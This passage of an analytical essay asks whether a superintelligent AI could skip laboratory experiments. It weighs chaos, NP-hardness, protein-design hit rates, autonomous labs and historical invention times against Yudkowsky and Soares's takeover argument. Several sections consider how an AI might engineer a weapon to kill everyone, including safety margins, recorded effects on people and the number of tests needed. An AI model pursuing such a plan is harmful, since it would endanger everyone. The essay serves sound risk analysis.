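Chemists increasingly use neural networks for the first of these steps. A machine-learned interatomic potential predicts the forces directly from the positions of the atoms, without solving for the electrons each time, so chemists can simulate far more atoms than DFT can handle. The training examples usually come from DFT, though, and Luise and colleagues point out that models trained on DFT data inherit its limitations. For example, Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million DFT calculations released by Meta and its partners, used the functional that scored 3.2 kcal/mol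 in the comparison with Skala. A potential that reproduced these calculations perfectly would still have that functional's errors. Luise and colleagues hope to use Skala to produce better examples for larger molecules, which would improve the networks trained on them.

Simulating atoms is also slow. Atoms vibrate so quickly that each step can cover only about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, so one second of movement takes 10¹⁵ steps. At a thousand steps per second, that would take almost 32,000 years, and the steps must be run in order because each depends on the one before. Researchers can simulate longer times by treating groups of atoms as single units or by concentrating on rare, important events. These methods often work, but they leave out details, as Kelly said any simulation faster than reality must. Researchers usually check by experiment whether the missing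 details matter.

### Eight bounces

Some predictions would fail even on a perfect computer. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting conditions grows exponentially until the prediction is useless.

Suppose a ball is bouncing among round pins on a table. Its centre is 2 centimetres from a pin's centre when they collide, and it then travels 10 centimetres to the next pin. If the ball arrives d centimetres to one side of its predicted path, it hits the pin where the surface is tilted by an extra d/2 radians. A bounce doubles the effect of a tilt, so the ball leaves d radians off its predicted direction and is about 10d centimetres off course when it reaches the next pin. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by about ten, or by more if the blow is glancing.

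If somebody knew the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻⁸ centimetres, the error in its predicted position would grow to a centimetre after eight bounces. Soon afterwards the ball would miss a pin it was predicted to hit. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only three bounces. A superintelligence with the same measurement would do no better, however well it knew the laws of motion.

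Weather is the best-known practical case, and meteorologists have usually put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. AI models trained on decades of past weather have made forecasts within that limit faster and better. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, produces a ten-day forecast in about a minute, and it beat the leading conventional model on most measures. Researchers later got useful forecasts from it more than 30 days ahead, but only by adjusting its starting conditions to fit weather that had already happened. The two-week limit may therefore be due in large part to poor knowledge of today's atmosphere. Forecasters can't use future weather to correct that knowledge, so forecasting much further ahead would require better observations and better ways of using them.

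Some features of chaotic systems are predictable. The molecules of air in a tyre collide chaotically, but a mechanic can predict the pressure because it depends only on their average behaviour. People also cope with chaos by correcting as they go. A pilot can't forecast every gust but can land the plane by seeing each gust's effect and steering against it. An AI that could monitor its plan and adjust it would need much less foresight than one that had to specify everything in advance. However, it would need instruments to observe what was happening and some means of intervening.

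### Hard problems and easy cases

*Contra EY*, a 2022 LessWrong essay that disputes Yudkowsky's account of how an AI would kill everyone, includes a more general argument against replacing experiments with simulation. An AI that perfected its inventions this way would need to simulate physical systems efficiently as well as accurately. The essay argues that this is doubtful because some of the problems involved may be NP-hard. No known method always solves an NP-hard problem exactly in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

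A familiar example is finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and each added city multiplies the number. If no efficient general method exists for solving this problem, a superintelligence will not find one.

NP-hardness describes the worst cases, so it doesn't show that every case is hard. If the 20 cities lie around the coast of a round island, the shortest route follows the coast. For ordinary distances, a fast method also exists that always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest. Finding the most stable shape of a protein is NP-hard in some simplified models, yet AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, does well on many natural proteins. One likely reason is that evolution tends to keep proteins that fold reliably, so the proteins found in nature are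 not the worst cases.

Approximate answers are often enough, too. A reader of the follow-up essay remarked that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, does not play perfect chess but would still beat the reader. This reasoning applies to contests, where an AI's approximations only have to be better than its opponent's. It applies less well to chemistry, where the AI's predictions have to be accurate enough for the job, however poor its rivals' predictions are. A molecule that is unstable in water will fall apart even if the AI understands it better than its rivals do.

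A better reply, from a commenter on *Contra EY*, is that an inventor can choose which problems to solve. An AI that could predict only some proteins well would build with those. The design might be larger and have more parts than an ideal one, but it would be more likely to work. This weakens the sceptical argument considerably, because even if no known method can predict how some materials behave, an inventor may not need them.

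Engineers already design digital chips to keep small errors from growing. Each stage of a chip restores the signal to a clear 0 or 1. Designers can simulate a chip with billions of transistors before anyone builds it, largely because of this correction, but also because manufacturers have measured the transistors exhaustively. An AI would have the same advantage when it used parts that people have already tested. If it needed a part that nobody had ever made, it would have to trust its calculations or have someone test the part.

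An AI could choose the parts of a weapon, but not the bodies, buildings and weather that the weapon would encounter. According to the follow-up essay, the human body is far too complex and varied to model exactly, and a weapon meant to kill everyone would have to work despite that variation. Readers objected that an attacker could use something whose effects on people are already recorded, and so would not have to derive them from physics. The objection holds for recorded effects, since the AI could look them up.

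An attacker could also allow a margin for error. Bridge engineers make a bridge much stronger than the heaviest likely load requires, so they don't need to predict the weight of every lorry that will cross it. But they know roughly how heavy lorries get because people have weighed them. An AI could choose a margin in the same way if the records showed how much people and places vary. If the records did not cover the unusual cases, it would have to run tests or guess, and the plan's success would depend on those cases because it must leave no survivors.

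## How often do AI designs work the first time they are tested?

The hit rate is the share of computer-made designs that work when a laboratory first tests them. It measures how far calculation has already replaced trial and error. Raising the hit rate from one in a thousand to one in four reduces the tests needed for each success from about a thousand to about four. Most published hit rates come from protein design, where many current programs build on AlphaFold.

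### AlphaFold and its archive

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a contest to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Most of its predictions were nearly as accurate as the measurements. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

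AlphaFold 2 usually predicted one static shape for each protein. It gave little information about how the protein moves, what it does in a cell, or how changing a single amino acid would affect it. It also left out the metals, DNA and drug molecules that many proteins bind to.

Both sides can cite AlphaFold as evidence. Rival teams had the same public data and did much worse, so better use of existing data made the difference, which fits Yudkowsky's argument. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures measured by experiment and stored in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories have contributed to since 1971. It also compared related proteins from many species, which show what evolution has tried. A sceptic can therefore say that AlphaFold predicts the result of a kind of experiment that biologists had already done about 170,000 times. Few other fields have an archive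 as large and accurate, so success with proteins may not carry over to them.

### From one in a thousand to one in four

Protein designers work in the opposite direction, starting with a job and looking for a chain of amino acids that does it. The job is usually to stick, or bind, to a chosen target protein, as many medicines do. Older methods generally succeeded less than 1% of the time, and less than 0.01% for some targets, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*.

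*BindCraft* (2024), by Martin Pacesa and colleagues, reports success rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the target. As *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* explains, the program starts with a random chain of amino acids, uses AlphaFold 2 to predict how the chain would sit against the target, and then adjusts the chain to raise AlphaFold's confidence score for the fit.

Antibodies, which the immune system uses to recognise intruders, are harder to design because they bind with flexible loops. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (Chai Discovery Team, 2025) reports that earlier hit rates for computer-designed antibodies rarely exceeded 0.1%. The team chose 52 targets with no known antibody in the Protein Data Bank and tested up to 20 designs of each type per target. In a single round, 109 of 701 antibody fragments (16%) bound, and half of the targets had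 at least one binder. The same system did much better with miniproteins, which are small and comparatively rigid.

As a stricter test of novelty, Stark, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *BoltzGen*, chose nine targets that had no close relative in any measured structure of two proteins bound together. For each target, they generated 60,000 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) on a computer and sent 15 to a laboratory. They found strong binders for six of the nine targets, and for six again when they designed other proteins instead of nanobodies. Two company reports on antibodies, *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025) and Nabla Bio's *JAM-2* (2025), also describe binders for at least half of the targets tried.

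People ran the design software in these studies, but the AI company Anthropic gave that work to Claude, its general-purpose AI (*How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, 2026). Two versions of Claude researched the targets, chose a binding site on each, ran publicly available design programs and delivered 30 designs per target in each campaign. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, a hit rate of 27%, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic considers typical. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports a 49% hit rate for the designs Claude ranked first for each target, so Claude could partly predict which designs would work.

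| Study | Type of design | Targets with a binder | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai Discovery Team | Antibody fragments | 26 of 52 | 109 of 701 (16%) |
| Chai Discovery Team | Miniproteins | 5 of 5 | 75 of 111 (68%) |
| Stark and colleagues | Nanobodies, novel targets | 6 of 9 (strong binders) | 15 tested per target |
| *Latent-X2* | Antibody fragments | 9 of 18 | 4 to 24 tested per target |
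| *JAM-2* | Full antibodies | 16 of 16 (all formats) | 18% on average |
| Shanehsazzadeh | Miniproteins | 14 of 15 | 354 of 1,320 (27%) |

Anthropic's result has not been peer-reviewed, and Claude had a good deal of human help. Its instructions ran to about 16,000 words and included an expert designer's working knowledge. Six of the targets came from public design contests, and pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* notes that Claude had access to the entries for four of them, although Anthropic told it not to start from existing binders. The testing was careful, though, and Adaptyv Bio, one of the laboratories, did not know which version of Claude had made the designs it tested.

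Hit rates also depend heavily on the target. *ProteoCraft* (2026) reports that 29 of 35 miniproteins, or 83%, bound to a protein called PD-L1. But PD-L1 is a popular target among drug designers, and Stark and colleagues found 37 entries in the Protein Data Bank that show it attached to another protein. Training on that archive therefore gives a program many examples of what binds to PD-L1. By contrast, none of Claude's 90 designs for a smooth, flexible bacterial protein had confirmed binding. A system with a hit rate of 83% on one popular target is therefore not necessarily better than one that achieved 16% across 52 unfamiliar targets.

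### Sticking is not working

In nearly all of these studies, a design "worked" if it stuck to its target in a laboratory instrument. The Chai Discovery Team counted a design as a hit when the instrument's signal was more than three times the background and exceeded the background by a fixed minimum. This is a reasonable test of binding, but as Stark and colleagues write, it does not show whether a molecule will reach its target in the body, remain stable there, bind to other molecules or have the desired effect.

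A design that has the desired effect may not be binding its target as intended. In one of their experiments, the researchers designed short protein chains to stop a bacterial protein from pairing with another copy of itself, which the bacteria need it to do. Of 1,808 designs, 352 (about a fifth) slowed the bacteria's growth at least fourfold. The researchers then altered the part of each design that was supposed to touch the target. This change should have disabled any design that worked as intended, but only 54 designs, or 3% of the total, lost their effect.

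An attacker might not care why a design worked, as long as it did. But a designer who misunderstands why a part works will find it hard to predict what it will do in different surroundings, such as inside a larger device. None of the binders in Anthropic's study had its structure measured, so nobody yet knows whether they bind their targets the way Claude predicted.

### Genomes and cells

Biologists have also used AI to design complete genomes, whose many parts must work together. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, first released in 2025 and published in Science in August 2026, King, Driscoll and colleagues had AI models write genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. According to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*, 16 of the roughly 300 candidate genomes, or about 5%, produced viable viruses.

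The figure is high for a complete genome, but the models were trained on a very large number of natural phage genomes, and the researchers used one of the best-studied phages as a template. The arrangements the models proposed were close to ones evolution had already tested. The team kept viruses that cause disease in people out of the training data, so the models had no comparable examples of those.

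Programs have had less success at predicting how a living cell will respond to a change to its genes. When a biologist switches one gene on or off, the activity of thousands of others may shift. In a 2025 article in Nature Methods, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with simple methods of predicting these shifts. For cells in which two genes had been changed at once, none of the seven models predicted the shifts more accurately than a method that just added together the measured effects of changing each gene alone. That method leaves out any interaction between the two genes.

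Other researchers have since replied that the usual scores are poorly suited to the task, and that some deep-learning models beat simple methods on better scores. Even if they are right, beating simple methods is a very low standard. Many binders work on the first attempt because binding depends mainly on the shapes of two molecules, and the Protein Data Bank contains many examples of such shapes. A cell's response depends on thousands of interacting molecules, and measurements of it vary with the type of cell and the laboratory conditions. A plan that relied on predicting effects on living bodies would need to predict cell responses as well as binding.

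### Letting the AI test its ideas

An AI with access to a laboratory does not have to be right the first time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the AI model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to look for a cheaper mixture for making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, the robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next set. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the cost per gram of protein was 40% below the previous best, and the yield was 27% higher, according to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

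GPT-5 needed tens of thousands of tests to find this useful improvement. It did not work out the best mixture from the chemistry literature and then confirm it. A superintelligence would presumably have needed fewer tests, but nobody knows how many fewer, because the published results do not show how much of the answer was already in the literature.

*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) compares testing with prediction more directly. Aptamers are short strands of DNA or RNA that fold and bind to a target. AI agents designed aptamers for myoglobin, a muscle protein, in three rounds and received the laboratory results after each. In the first round, 20 of 196 new designs bound. The rate fell to 9 of 244 in the second, when the researchers began to remove strands that stuck to the testing material instead of the myoglobin. In the third round, it rose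 to 184 of 549, or about a third.

The researchers also checked whether software could have replaced the laboratory rounds. They gave the third-round designs to nine prediction tools that had no access to the results, and the tools did worse than the agents that had learned from testing. One tool could reject strands that would not fold properly, but it had no information about myoglobin. The second round also showed that some apparent successes were false, which the agents could not have discovered by thinking longer about the designs.

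### An enzyme in the database

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) is closer to Yudkowsky's argument that people overlook most of what their data contain. It reports that Claude noticed a system of genes in existing DNA records. About 950 copies of Claude searched a database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 leads, work that would have taken an expert weeks or months. One copy spotted a row of short, repeating pieces of DNA beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

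Biologists already knew of the enzyme at the centre of the system. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic considered the new parts to be the repeating DNA and an additional protein of unknown function. Anthropic's results are in a preprint that other scientists have not reviewed.

Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then questioned whether Claude had made the discovery without help from his team's research. He told The New York Times that his team had studied the same system for four years, had used Claude regularly for the last three, and had given it important findings that the team has not yet published, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet (*Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*). Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that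 it had not trained Claude on what users typed, and that its biologists could not see those conversations.

Outsiders cannot settle this from the public record. If Anthropic is right, Claude found in a day something that people had also found in the same kind of data, which supports the claim that a faster mind could get more out of existing records. If Mestre's suspicion is right, the case mainly shows that an AI can pass on what people tell it. Either way, Claude found only a pattern, and nobody yet knows what the system does. Human scientists carried out all the laboratory experiments that followed the search.

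### Proofs need no laboratory

A mathematician can check a proof by reading it, and if the proof is written in a suitable formal language, a computer can check every step. An AI can therefore try thousands of proofs and throw away the ones that fail. Its hit rate hardly matters, because each test is so quick. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that most recent discoveries made with AI had come from fields where checking is fast. Its example was the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of them decades old, which AI agents were by then solving at a rate of several a month.

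Computer checking shows that a proof establishes the statement written in the formal language, but a person still has to make sure that this statement matches the intended one. Readers can also miss errors in proofs that nobody has formalised.

A calculation can show what a theory in physics predicts, but someone has to observe the world to find out whether the prediction is true. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* overlooks this when it groups physics with mathematics as a field where computation alone can verify ideas. Rapid progress in mathematics is good evidence that AI systems can reason well, and it should improve their calculations about proteins and materials. But it does not supply the facts about a particular cell or factory that those calculations need.

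### One part or ten

How a hit rate affects a plan depends on whether the plan needs one success or many. If each design works with probability h, independently of the others, then all n designs fail with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, and at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. At a hit rate of 27%, ten designs give a 96% chance of at least one success. At the older rate of 0.1%, the same chance would take about 3,100 designs. For anyone who needs only one binder, computational design has therefore already cut the number of laboratory tests by more than 99%.

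If a device has k different parts that must all work, and nobody tests the parts first, it succeeds with probability hᵏ, where h is the hit rate for each part. With ten parts and a hit rate of 27%, that is about one in 490,000. With the 49% hit rate of Claude's first-ranked designs, measured by whether they bound, it would be about one in 1,250. Even at a hit rate of 90%, a device with ten parts would fail about two times in three. A device with fifty parts would need a hit rate of 98.6% to have an even chance of working.

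A modest amount of testing greatly improves these odds. If an AI could have a laboratory test 20 designs for each of the ten parts, 200 tests in all, it would have about a 98% chance of finding a working version of every part, even at a hit rate of 27%. Without testing, it would need a hit rate of 99.8% to have the same chance.

An AI that couldn't run tests might instead put 20 versions of each part into the device and rely on at least one of each to work. This would give the same odds only if the failed versions did no harm. That might be true of a loose mixture of molecules, but in a machine whose parts must fit together, a bad part can jam the good ones.

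The formula also wrongly assumes that designs fail independently. At a hit rate of 27%, the chance of 90 independent failures in a row is about one in two trillion, yet Claude's designs for the smooth bacterial protein failed 90 times in a row. Some targets are much harder than others, and extra designs for a hard target may all fail for the same reason. An AI without laboratory results would have to recognise the hard targets in advance, because it couldn't wait for designs to fail and then choose a different target.

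Parts that work separately can also fail when combined, so someone would need to test the assembled device too. The phage genomes worked much more often than hᵏ would predict for so many interacting parts, probably because the models stayed close to a natural genome whose parts already worked together. A device unlike anything in nature or industry would have no such template.

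## How far can experiments be sped up or skipped?

An AI that cannot calculate everything it needs has to test some of its designs, and testing takes time. Critics who believe testing would hold back a superintelligence often point to how long past inventions took.

### Thirty years per invention

*Contra EY* starts from a list of projects that people finished unusually fast. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 fighter in 143 days, and Moderna had a first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. The essay sets these cases aside because each team was building on decades of earlier work. It argues that a machine unlike anything in existence would be more like the first aeroplane than the P-80, and it lists slower examples:

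| Technology | Period counted | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Wright brothers' first work to mass production | 27 |
| Submarine | First working model to one able to sink a warship | 63 |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's relativity paper to Hiroshima | 40 |
| mRNA vaccine | First synthesis to mass production | 36 |
| LED lighting | Experimental device to commercial lighting | at least 30 |
| Digital photography | Development to overtaking film on cost and quality | about 30 |

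The essay concludes from these cases that an AI, however intelligent, would need at least 30 years to develop a new kind of machine. Until it had its own machines, it would have to rely on people to do the physical work, and its faster thinking wouldn't make them work faster.

Readers of the essay objected that these periods include much more than testing. Few people worked on submarines for most of those 63 years, some inventions had to wait for better materials or tools, and money and regulation also caused delays. One reader asked how much of the 36 years of mRNA work went into finding a use for the idea. Another pointed out that about 200,000 aeroplanes served in the First World War, only around 15 years after the Wrights began.

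The starting date also matters a great deal. Relativity explains why a nucleus holds so much energy, but nobody knew a practical way to release it until Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium at the end of 1938. The bombing of Hiroshima followed less than seven years later. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had already split uranium in 1934 without realising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken apart, but other scientists largely ignored her. In this case, better thinking about existing results could have saved four years.

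*Contra EY* also cites economists who found that keeping the number of transistors on a chip growing at a steady rate takes about 18 times as much research effort as it did in 1971. If discoveries keep getting harder, some of an AI's extra ability will go into maintaining the pace. But extra effort did maintain that pace for decades, and an AI that could copy itself could add a lot more.

None of the essay's examples separates the time people spent waiting for test results from the time they spent on other work, so they are poor evidence that an AI would need 30 years. They are better evidence that it would need more than a week, since even the wartime bomb project took years with enormous funding and some of the world's best physicists.

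### The trip to the grocery store

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses a shopping trip to explain how waiting limits the benefit of fast thought. Someone spends two hours riding a horse to the store and back, and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times faster cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour. The whole trip drops from three hours to 1 hour 12 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times faster.

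If p is the share of the original time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 2/3 and s = 10, the trip is 1 / (1/3 + 1/15) = 2.5 times faster. Even if the car arrived instantly, the trip would be only three times faster.

Suppose *Contra EY* is right that people would need 30 years for a new machine. How much time an AI could save depends almost entirely on what share of those years would go on waiting for tests and construction, which nobody has measured. An AI that thought instantly would still need 15 years if the share were half, three years if it were a tenth, and less than four months if it were a hundredth.

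The formula also assumes the amount of testing stays the same, which Yudkowsky and Soares dispute. If better planning cut the waiting time to a tenth, the term 1 − p would become (1 − p)/10. The greatest possible speed-up for a project that was originally half waiting would rise from 2-fold to 20-fold.

### Ways to wait less

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest six ways to speed up or skip experiments. One is to find the answer in old data. Their example is that AIs can learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. This works because engineers have already measured how motors and joints behave, so it is weaker evidence about things that nobody has measured. *Think Twice* (2013), a blog post replying to Kelly, gives historical examples of overlooked inventions. The Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but as far as anyone knows, nobody flew in one until 1783. People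 also made lenses for more than two thousand years before they made a microscope. However, these examples were chosen with hindsight, and they don't show how many overlooked inventions remain or whether any would help an AI kill everyone.

An AI could also look for a quicker test that is just as reliable. *Think Twice* suggests dropping a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A one-centimetre fall takes about 0.05 seconds, some 75 times faster than the roughly 3.4 seconds from the top of the tower. The substitute works because gravity accelerates both objects equally. Biology offers fewer such substitutes. The post proposes chemical systems that imitate a cell's processes at higher speed, but someone would have to compare them with real cells before trusting the results.

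Many quick tests together may be reliable even when no single one is. Suppose a quick test gives the right yes-or-no answer 70% of the time. If a laboratory runs it 25 times at once and takes the majority answer, that answer will be right about 98% of the time. This works only if the errors are independent. If the test uses mouse cells and mice respond differently from humans, repeating the test won't correct the error.

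Laboratories already run large numbers of tests side by side. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. The GPT-5 experiment with protein mixtures included more than 36,000 tests in six rounds. At one test a day, they would have taken almost a century. But running tests together doesn't remove the wait between rounds. If cells take three days to respond and each of six rounds depends on the one before, the work takes at least 18 days, even if each round tests a hundred million samples.

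Another suggestion is to combine several questions in one complicated experiment and work out the separate answers afterwards. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 samples contains a substance. A technician can number the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures. The first mixture contains a little of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second a little of every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. The technician tests all ten mixtures at the same time, and the pattern of positive results gives the number of the sample with the substance, so ten tests replace up to 1,000. If two samples contain the substance, the pattern becomes ambiguous, and the technician will need more mixtures or a second round. An AI could design far more elaborate combinations, but it would still need to know roughly what kind of answer to expect.

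Better equipment can also shorten the wait. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might order a single bacterium that could make many different drugs, instead of asking a laboratory for each one. They also imagine bacteria that respond to radio signals, so that the AI could direct its experiments without waiting for people to carry out instructions. Either kind of bacterium would be a great help once it existed, but it would be a new invention and would probably need several rounds of testing.

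Their last suggestion is to skip the tests by building something that works whichever of the AI's ten best guesses is right. Engineers do this on a small scale when they make a plug that fits several kinds of socket. The device fails if all ten guesses are wrong, and each extra mechanism adds parts that must also work. This approach could save a lot of time if the AI knew the answer was one of a few possibilities, but an AI that had misunderstood the problem would not know which possibilities to include.

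### Genomes, probes and clocks

Yudkowsky and Soares support their case with the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA. It had a budget of $3 billion and a schedule of 15 years, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. They attribute this to researchers who kept finding and removing whatever was slowing them down. They say that most of the genome was mapped in the last two years, which is slightly wrong. Most of the sequencing took place in about 15 months before a draft in June 2000, almost three years before the project ended. Sequencing did speed up, but finishing in 13 years instead of 15 is a modest gain. Later progress supports them better, since new instruments can read a human genome in about a day, though those instruments took years of engineering and testing to develop.

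Their next example is space probes. Software engineers try things constantly because a failed attempt does little harm. A probe team gets only one launch, so it spends years getting the details right and gives the probe instruments that can run new experiments by remote control. This shows that people rely less on trial and error when failure does more harm. But builders shake, heat and freeze their probes on the ground before launch, and they learned much of what they know from failures. NASA's first six Ranger missions to the Moon all failed, and the seventh succeeded in 1964.

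General relativity supports Yudkowsky and Soares better. Astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun in 1919 and found that the Sun's gravity had bent the starlight as Einstein predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this test came eight years after the theory and that careful thinkers didn't need it, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Astronomers had known about the oddity since 1859. So old data provided strong evidence for a new theory, though astronomers had taken many decades to collect them.

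The eight years start in 1911, when Einstein first calculated how far the Sun would bend starlight. His answer was half the correct value. A German expedition travelled to Crimea to check it during the eclipse of 1914, but the outbreak of the First World War prevented the measurement. Einstein finished his theory in 1915 and doubled the prediction. He corrected the mistake by reasoning before anyone had measured the bending, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But for four years one of the best physicists in history had the wrong number, and anyone who relied on it to build a device would have built it wrong.

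Yudkowsky and Soares use GPS as an example of building for more than one possibility. According to relativity, clocks in GPS orbits run fast by about 38 millionths of a second a day, which would soon ruin the system's accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the satellites had two clocks, one that followed Einstein's theory and one that didn't. In fact, a test satellite launched in 1977 carried an atomic clock with a correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by an amount within about 1% of the prediction, and then switched it on. The design let them launch before settling the question, but they still needed the experiment, because they used the satellite's own signal to decide which setting was right.

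### How well thinking replaces testing

Economists have a formula for how far one input can stand in for another, called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Let T be the amount of thinking and E the amount of experimenting, and set both to 1 at today's level. If the two have equal weight, the pace of progress Y is

Y = (½E^ρ + ½T^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily thinking replaces experiments. If ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. With E fixed at 1, T^ρ shrinks toward zero as thinking increases without limit, and Y can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ). As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Y = √(E × T), which has no ceiling.

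| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times as much thinking | Pace with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 times today's | 2 times today's |
| −0.5 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 10.4 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 31.6 times | no limit |

When ρ is −1, the formula matches the one for the shopping trip with half the time spent waiting, and thinking does not reduce the need for tests. The six suggestions from Yudkowsky and Soares are in effect reasons to believe ρ is closer to zero.

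The ceilings come from *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a LessWrong essay about AI research, where the experiments are computer programs and the scarce input is computing power. Economists who have studied ordinary production put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. The essay gives reasons to doubt that these estimates apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of workers to equipment changed by only about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. Estimates of ρ also tend to be nearer zero over longer periods, perhaps because people reorganise their work around whatever is plentiful. The essay's best guess for AI research is between −0.2 and 0.

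One reader challenged the formula itself by imagining a world in which a single slow researcher called Bob does all AI research. Starting from his own pace, Bob could use the formula to conclude that billions of superintelligences would make AI research only a few times faster. Real AI companies already work far faster than Bob would. The author replied that equal weights would be wrong in Bob's world, because his computers would mostly sit idle for lack of researchers. The reply is fair, but it means the ceiling depends on how scarce each input is today, as well as on ρ.

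Nobody has measured ρ for laboratory science, so applying the table to chemistry or biology is only an illustration. ρ may be lower there than in AI research, because making an AI more efficient lets programmers run more experiments on the same computers, but better software doesn't make bacteria divide sooner. When thinking is very plentiful, a small difference in ρ has a large effect. If one person thinks intelligence could make laboratory science twice as fast and another thinks 30 times as fast, they may disagree only about whether ρ is −1 or −0.2.

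### Two bombs, one test

The designers of the 1945 atomic bombs had to decide how much testing they could skip. The United States dropped bombs of two designs, and it used the simpler one on Hiroshima without a full test. The physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed both, trusted the simpler design enough to skip the test, and they had too little enriched uranium to spare for one.

The Manhattan Project physicists did not trust the plutonium design later used on Nagasaki enough to use it untested, so they exploded one in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Before this test, called Trinity, they held a betting pool on how powerful the explosion would be. Their guesses ranged from nothing to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, and the result was somewhat over 20,000.

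Both Los Alamos bomb designs worked at the first full-scale attempt. This is evidence against the claim that a radically new device must fail several times before it works, especially since the builders had only human intelligence and primitive computers. But succeeding without an earlier full-scale test still required many experiments. Los Alamos had spent two years measuring materials and testing components, and it ran a very large number of partial tests for the plutonium design.

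The laboratory had planned to use the simpler design for plutonium as well. In 1944 one of those measurements, on the first plutonium made in a reactor, showed that this would not work, so the laboratory reorganised itself around the harder design. Better theorists might have foreseen the problem, but the designers needed a sample to find out how serious it was. If they had ordered the finished bomb without that measurement, it would have failed.

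The physicists did not test the bomb whose behaviour they could predict most easily. A superintelligence could presumably skip testing more complicated devices, but it would still need somebody to have measured the materials' properties.

### Returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about the benefits of AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei tried to estimate how much all these limits matter. He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He then considered the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps with a given task. A project may be short of something that intelligence can't supply, just as an air force with too few planes gains nothing from hiring more pilots.

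Amodei names five such limits. The outside world moves at its own speed, and many experiments must be done in sequence. Some data don't exist, and like Kelly he gives particle physics as an example. Some systems are chaotic or too complex to predict. People impose laws and are slow to change their habits, and the laws of physics set absolute limits. He expects these limits to restrict AIs severely at first and less as AIs find ways around them, for example by developing cell experiments that replace slow animal studies.

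For biology, he guesses that such AIs could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that most progress in the field comes from a handful of discoveries, perhaps one major new tool or technique a year, and that these depend more on ingenuity than on long experiments. As evidence, he notes that the same few researchers often make several of them, and that biologists knew about CRISPR from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see what they could do with it. He therefore thinks AIs could make such discoveries at least ten times faster.

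He is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments and new equipment take a certain time and researchers have to repeat the cycle some minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because many projects could run side by side. These views are consistent if the limit is more an initial delay than a fixed rate of progress.

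A reader quoted in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, wondered how anyone could be confident that most of these limits can't be overcome. Amodei himself expects AIs to overcome many of them eventually. The two sides disagree about how long this will take, and neither has a calculation to settle it.

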